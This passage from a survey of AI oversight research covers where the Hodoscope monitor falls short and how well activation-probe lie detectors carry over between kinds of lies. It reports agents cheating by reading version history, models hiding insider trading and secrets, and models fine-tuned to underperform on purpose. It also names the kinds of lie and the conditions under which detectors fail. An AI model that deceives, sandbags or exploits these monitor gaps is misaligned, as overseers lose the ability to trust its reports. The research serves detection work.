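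Another assumption is that reviewers recognise misbehaviour when they see it. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which an agent read the version history to find the answer, and the model called it "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after the researchers described the exploit. A hurried person could make the same mistake, and in the case studies the researchers themselves did the reviewing. A cluster of similar actions may be easier to recognise as cheating than a single one.

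Once someone has found a new kind of misbehaviour, developers can add examples of it to an ordinary monitor's instructions. Zhong and colleagues tried this with six examples from ImpossibleBench. AUC rose from 0.619 to 0.684 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.679 to 0.712 for GPT-4.1. For the stronger GPT-5.4-mini, AUC fell from 0.967 to 0.926, and the share of cheating caught at a 5% false alarm rate fell from 86% to 58%. They suggest that the examples may have narrowed the model's attention to particular tricks. Developers would need to test even correct examples before using them.

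Hodoscope can also miss misbehaviour. It looks for differences between groups, so comparing a new model with its predecessor would not reveal misbehaviour that is equally common in both. Misbehaviour in a single run may form no visible cluster. Because the tool summarises one action at a time, it could also miss harm that appears only when several ordinary steps are read together, as in a decomposition attack. But unlike Leong's alarm, Hodoscope does not depend on a monitor's scores, so it could reveal new misbehaviour that the monitor scores like harmless work, if that misbehaviour is common enough in one group.

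## Lie detectors trained on one kind of lie and tested on others

Hodoscope works from an agent's visible actions, but a lie may leave no visible sign. The reply "I do not know the answer" is a lie only if the model does know, and a monitor that reads only the transcript often can't tell whether it does. The model's activations might reveal the difference, so researchers have trained probes on them to detect lies. Many of these probes do very well on one kind of lie and badly on others.

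### Training a lie detector without lies

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way of making training examples, which contain no finished lies. The developer runs a simple statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", through the model twice. The system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) tells the model to pretend to be an honest person the first time and a deceptive one the second time.

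The developer inserts the statement as the model's reply, so the words are the same under both instructions. The developer discards the activations from the last five tokens, so those that remain usually come from before the point where the statement becomes true or false. The developer then trains a logistic regression to predict from the remaining activations which instruction the model received.

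The probe gives a new reply a high score if the model's activations resemble those under the deceptive instruction. Natarajan and colleagues interpret this as detecting an intent to deceive. They trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer (a stage in the model's processing) and the choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUC and the facts for only 2.5%. We would expect this result whether the probes detect intent or merely detect an instruction.

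### Why a lie needs evidence of belief

A false statement is not a lie if the model is mistaken, so a test of lie detectors needs evidence of what the model believes. Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues published Liars' Bench, a large collection of lies and honest replies, in 2025. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) explains that the benchmark counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false. The benchmark treats whatever the model says consistently when it is under no pressure to lie as its belief.

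It is hard to check whether a model fine-tuned to lie believes that what it says is false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green, which is lying only if it still believes otherwise. The model might have come to believe the claim, or have learned to produce the sentence as a reflex. The paper reviews seven families of models trained to hide something and finds limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. For example, one model had been trained to treat every user as female and to deny knowing the user's gender. On new questions where gender mattered, it assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

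Cooney and colleagues also point out that showing a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore include in their datasets only lies that some method can expose, and these may be easier to detect than the lies that matter most.

Even a careful check can produce wrong labels. In one Liars' Bench dataset, a model under pressure gives a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question about hazardous knowledge. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answers that the dataset treats as correct. This second model disagreed with 34% of them in examples labelled as lies and 13% in examples labelled as honest. If every disagreement meant a wrong label, a perfect detector would have an AUC of only about 0.77.

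The checking model makes mistakes too, but another result supports the same conclusion. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on half of a dataset and tested them on the other half. On Mistral-Small-3.1, an open model, these probes had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.82 on the multiple-choice lies and 0.94 to 1.00 on three other kinds.

### Scores by kind of lie

Liars' Bench contains 72,863 replies from four open models, divided into seven datasets. The table covers six of the datasets and gives the AUC of two probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Both probes follow the method above, but one reads an early layer and the other the middle layer.

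| Dataset | What the model does when it lies | AUC, early layer | AUC, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | Follows an instruction to deceive the user about a simple fact | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Convincing game | Follows an instruction to mislead the user about itself, for example by claiming to be human | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Insider trading | Conceals that it traded on inside information | 0.93 | 0.34 |
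| Harm-pressure choice | Picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Gender secret | Denies knowing the user's gender, which it learned in fine-tuning | 0.45 | 0.52 |

In the seventh dataset, fine-tuned models answer wrongly when the prompt contains a certain kind of phrase.

Both probes did well when the prompt told the model to deceive, but neither did much better than chance on the secret learned in fine-tuning. On denials of dangerous knowledge, the early-layer probe was far worse than chance, rating an honest reply as more deceptive than a lie in 88% of pairs. Probing the middle layer instead fixed this but ruined detection of insider trading. Without labelled examples of a new kind of lie, a developer could not know which layer to use. The middle layer isn't a dependable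 fix for other models either. On Mistral, Moustafa and colleagues' probes scored only 0.13 to 0.14 on the same kind of denial at both depths they tested.

The score of 0.94 is also less impressive than it looks, because denials of knowledge make up 125 of the dataset's 139 lies but only 135 of its 2,000 honest replies. A rule that flagged every denial would have an AUC of 0.92 without reading any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore tested the probe only on replies consisting of exactly the same sentence, 78 of them lies and 112 honest. Its AUC fell to 0.78. About one in 40 probes with random weights scored 0.73 or higher, so 0.78 is better than chance would explain, but not by much. The lies and the honest denials also answered different questions, which may account for part of the score. The probe may have detected some hidden knowledge, but much less than the 0.94 implied.

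The middle-layer probe caught none of the 139 lies at a threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary replies. This failure was not visible from its AUC, and the same was true of probes left in place after a model update.

### A probe that tracks obedience

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, show with a simple example what a probe may be detecting instead of lies. A user asks for the sum of 7 and 6, and wants the answer in square brackets. The reply "(13)" is true but disobeys the instruction, while "[11]" is false but obeys it. A lie detector should find "[11]" more suspicious. A probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions usually did the opposite, with an AUC of 0.17.

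The researchers' explanation is that developers train language models to be honest, so a dishonest reply usually breaks a rule, and a probe can learn to recognise broken rules. Seven of the eight earlier probes they tested on Llama-3.3-70B scored below 0.40 on this test. The eighth scored 0.96, but its sign seems to be reversed, since it scored 0 on another test.

They also tested whether a persona affects the probes' scores. Three models answered factual questions in the role of 15 characters who deny established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist who calls the 1969 Moon landing a hoax. In the first version of the test, the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character, so the system prompt alone revealed the label. In the second version, both answers followed the character's prompt. The table gives the AUC on Llama for four of the earlier probes and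 a new one that the researchers designed.

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character's prompt | Square-bracket test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Stories in which a character has a reason to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Chats that repeat or contradict given information | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
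| Simple facts, some with an instruction to answer wrongly (new) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The first and third probes appeared to work only when the prompt revealed the answer. Natarajan and colleagues found a similar error in a more realistic setting. A system prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, and the user asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the ordinary probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe classifies truthful answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

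Some of the failures with personas depend on the definition of a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count a character's claim as a lie if the ordinary assistant would contradict it. Cooney and colleagues warn that a model playing a role may sincerely adopt the character's false belief, in which case its claim would not be a lie. The square-bracket test avoids this problem because it involves no character.

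The new probe's perfect score on that test is unsurprising, because the researchers built its training data to separate truth from obedience. Its results with personas are better evidence, because it trained on facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, with no personas, and still scored at least 0.90 in both versions on all three models. The method resembles the use of contrasting examples, which helped abuse classifiers.

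As with HateCheck, passing these tests does not rule out other weaknesses. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored nearly perfectly on the square-bracket test and two similar ones, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt. The low score must have had a cause that those three tests don't check for.

### Which training lies carry over

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, directly tested transfer between kinds of lie. They trained probes for four models on the instructed deception dataset, with no statement appearing in both the training and test sets. Probes with the most data and full access to the models' layers had an average AUC of 0.99 on new examples of instructed deception, but 0.67 on three other kinds of lie from Liars' Bench. On Llama, AUC fell by 0.18 for the convincing game, which also uses instructions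 to mislead, and by 0.49 for the multiple-choice lies, where the probe did no better than chance. Wrong labels may account for part of the drop on the multiple-choice lies, but a good detector should still have scored well above chance.

Increasing the training data from 100 to 3,000 transcripts raised AUC on instructed deception by about 0.06 for probes with access to activations. On other kinds of lie, AUC stayed level up to about 560 transcripts and then declined slightly. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra examples taught the probe details specific to one kind of lie. A developer who tested only on instructed deception would have missed the decline and kept collecting examples.

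Moustafa and colleagues changed the kind of lie in the training data instead of the amount. They added chats containing fabrications, omissions or exaggerations to a standard training set and tested the probes on four Liars' Bench datasets.

| Tested on | Best added training lies, earlier layer | Best added training lies, later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Exaggeration | Fabrication |
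| Gender secret | None | None |
| Harm-pressure choice | Fabrication | Omission |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Omission | Omission |

Training on omissions best prepared the detectors for denials of dangerous knowledge at both depths, which makes sense because both involve withholding something. The results show little other pattern, and the study has no significance tests. Training on a mixture of all three kinds never worked best, but each training set apparently had 1,000 added examples, so the mixture contained only about a third as many of each kind as a set devoted to that kind.

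Al Zami and colleagues got better results by training on mixed data. They used Llama, five Liars' Bench datasets and a set of honest and deceptive instructions. Probes trained on one of the six datasets had an average AUC of 0.73 on the others, and probes trained on five averaged 0.85 on the sixth. Without the denials of dangerous knowledge, the averages were 0.76 and 0.92. Combining datasets also increased the amount of training data, but Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that more of the same kind of lie would not have produced this gain. The gain was smaller for the most unusual kind of lie.

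### Lies that a model learned in training

In most of these tests, a prompt gives the model a reason to lie. A model that hides a goal it acquired in training might be harder to catch. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models into 13 versions, each with a secret, such as deliberately doing badly at maths questions in English. To check that the models held the relevant beliefs, they kept only replies in which the belief appeared in the model's written reasoning. They also checked that some of the secrets affected answers to new kinds of questions.

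| Detector | Average accuracy, prompted lies | Average accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 85% | 52% | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 81% | 65% | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Accuracy here is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest replies, so 50% is chance. Both probes still ranked the replies fairly well, so part of their loss in accuracy came from the threshold. A language model that read the written reasoning was 82% accurate on the trained lies, but the test favoured it because the researchers had excluded lies that left no sign in the reasoning.

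Two differences could explain the drop, since the trained lies were about different things and also came from fine-tuning. To separate these, Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary Qwen model to hide the user's gender. The instruction probe was still no more accurate than chance, so it failed on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The "Did you lie?" probe was 85% accurate on the prompted version, so fine-tuning probably caused its decline.

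Testing errors can make lie detectors look better than they are, as happened with classifiers on the Waseem and Hovy tweets. An earlier study reported that the instruction probe caught at least 96% of lies with a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found that the published code set the threshold differently from the method described. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73% of lies on a role-play dataset.

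### One general signal or several

Researchers disagree about what these failures mean. Some think models have a general internal signal of dishonesty that better training data would isolate, while others think different kinds of deception need different probes.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that general signals of truthfulness exist alongside narrower ones. They trained probes on five kinds of true and false statements, such as facts about the world, facts about fictional worlds and logical inferences. A probe trained on any one of these did well on the other four. But the probes had an AUC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie. In one, the model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt asked for dishonest statements, and the researchers counted a true statement as the lie because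 it was not what the user expected.

When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the kinds of lie they studied, it did well on each of them. So a general signal can exist even if a probe trained on one kind of lie doesn't find it. But this probe was tested only on kinds it had trained on, so the result doesn't show whether it would catch a new one. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds may evade a broadly trained detector.

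They also found a measure that predicts almost perfectly how well a probe transfers. It compares the weights *w*ₐ of a probe trained on one kind of lie with the weights *w*ᵦ of a probe trained on another:

similarity = *w*ₐᵀΣ*w*ᵦ / (√(*w*ₐᵀΣ*w*ₐ) × √(*w*ᵦᵀΣ*w*ᵦ))

Here Σ describes how the activations vary together in the test data, so the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. This correlation explained 98% of the variation in AUC. But if the probe trained on the second kind of lie is nearly perfect, agreeing with it is much the same as detecting the lies. And because the measure needs that probe, it can't forecast performance on a kind of lie for which nobody has examples.

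Natarajan and colleagues make the case for using several probes. They wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including evasion, concealment and lying under pressure, and trained a probe on each. Across ten test sets, the ordinary probe averaged an AUC of 0.69. The best single replacement, chosen on a small separate sample, averaged 0.72. Choosing the best of the 16 for each test set gave 0.80, but this required the test labels, so 0.80 is an upper limit.

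Two further checks were fairer. In the first, the researchers picked the probe that scored best on half of a test set. It was also the best of the 16 on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. This supports matching probes to threats, but only for a developer who has labelled examples of the threat. In the second, they generated test data for each of the 16 kinds of lie. The matching probe beat the ordinary one in 12 cases but was among the top three in only 8. Probes with different names, such as "forgery" and "white lie", often gave very similar scores, so there may be far fewer than 16 distinct signals.

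Cooney and colleagues used training data from the same study to make a single broader probe. Its median accuracy on prompted lies was 81%, against 84% for the ordinary version, though it did better on some models and worse on others. Varied training data does not always help, but this experiment did not test whether separate probes would have done better.

The new probe from von Klinski and colleagues is the best evidence that careful training data can isolate a more general signal of lying, because it worked on characters that weren't in its training data. But they tested it on short answers to factual questions, and detecting a model that is hiding a goal is much harder. Targeted probes are useful when a developer knows which kind of lie to expect. Neither approach has yet reliably detected an unfamiliar kind of lie.

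Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a lie. When a prompt asks for false statements, Ying and colleagues count a true statement as the lie, while von Klinski and colleagues count a false one. A probe that follows one definition will therefore be marked wrong on these prompts under the other, as happens when datasets define abuse differently.

All these approaches also have to work with few false alarms. Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors, including a new one that combined several signals. With thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest replies in each dataset, no detector caught as many as half of the lies from any of the four models. Another approach is to translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic's interpretability team is developing tools that do this and already uses them in some monitors, but Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities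 update* (December 2026) that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
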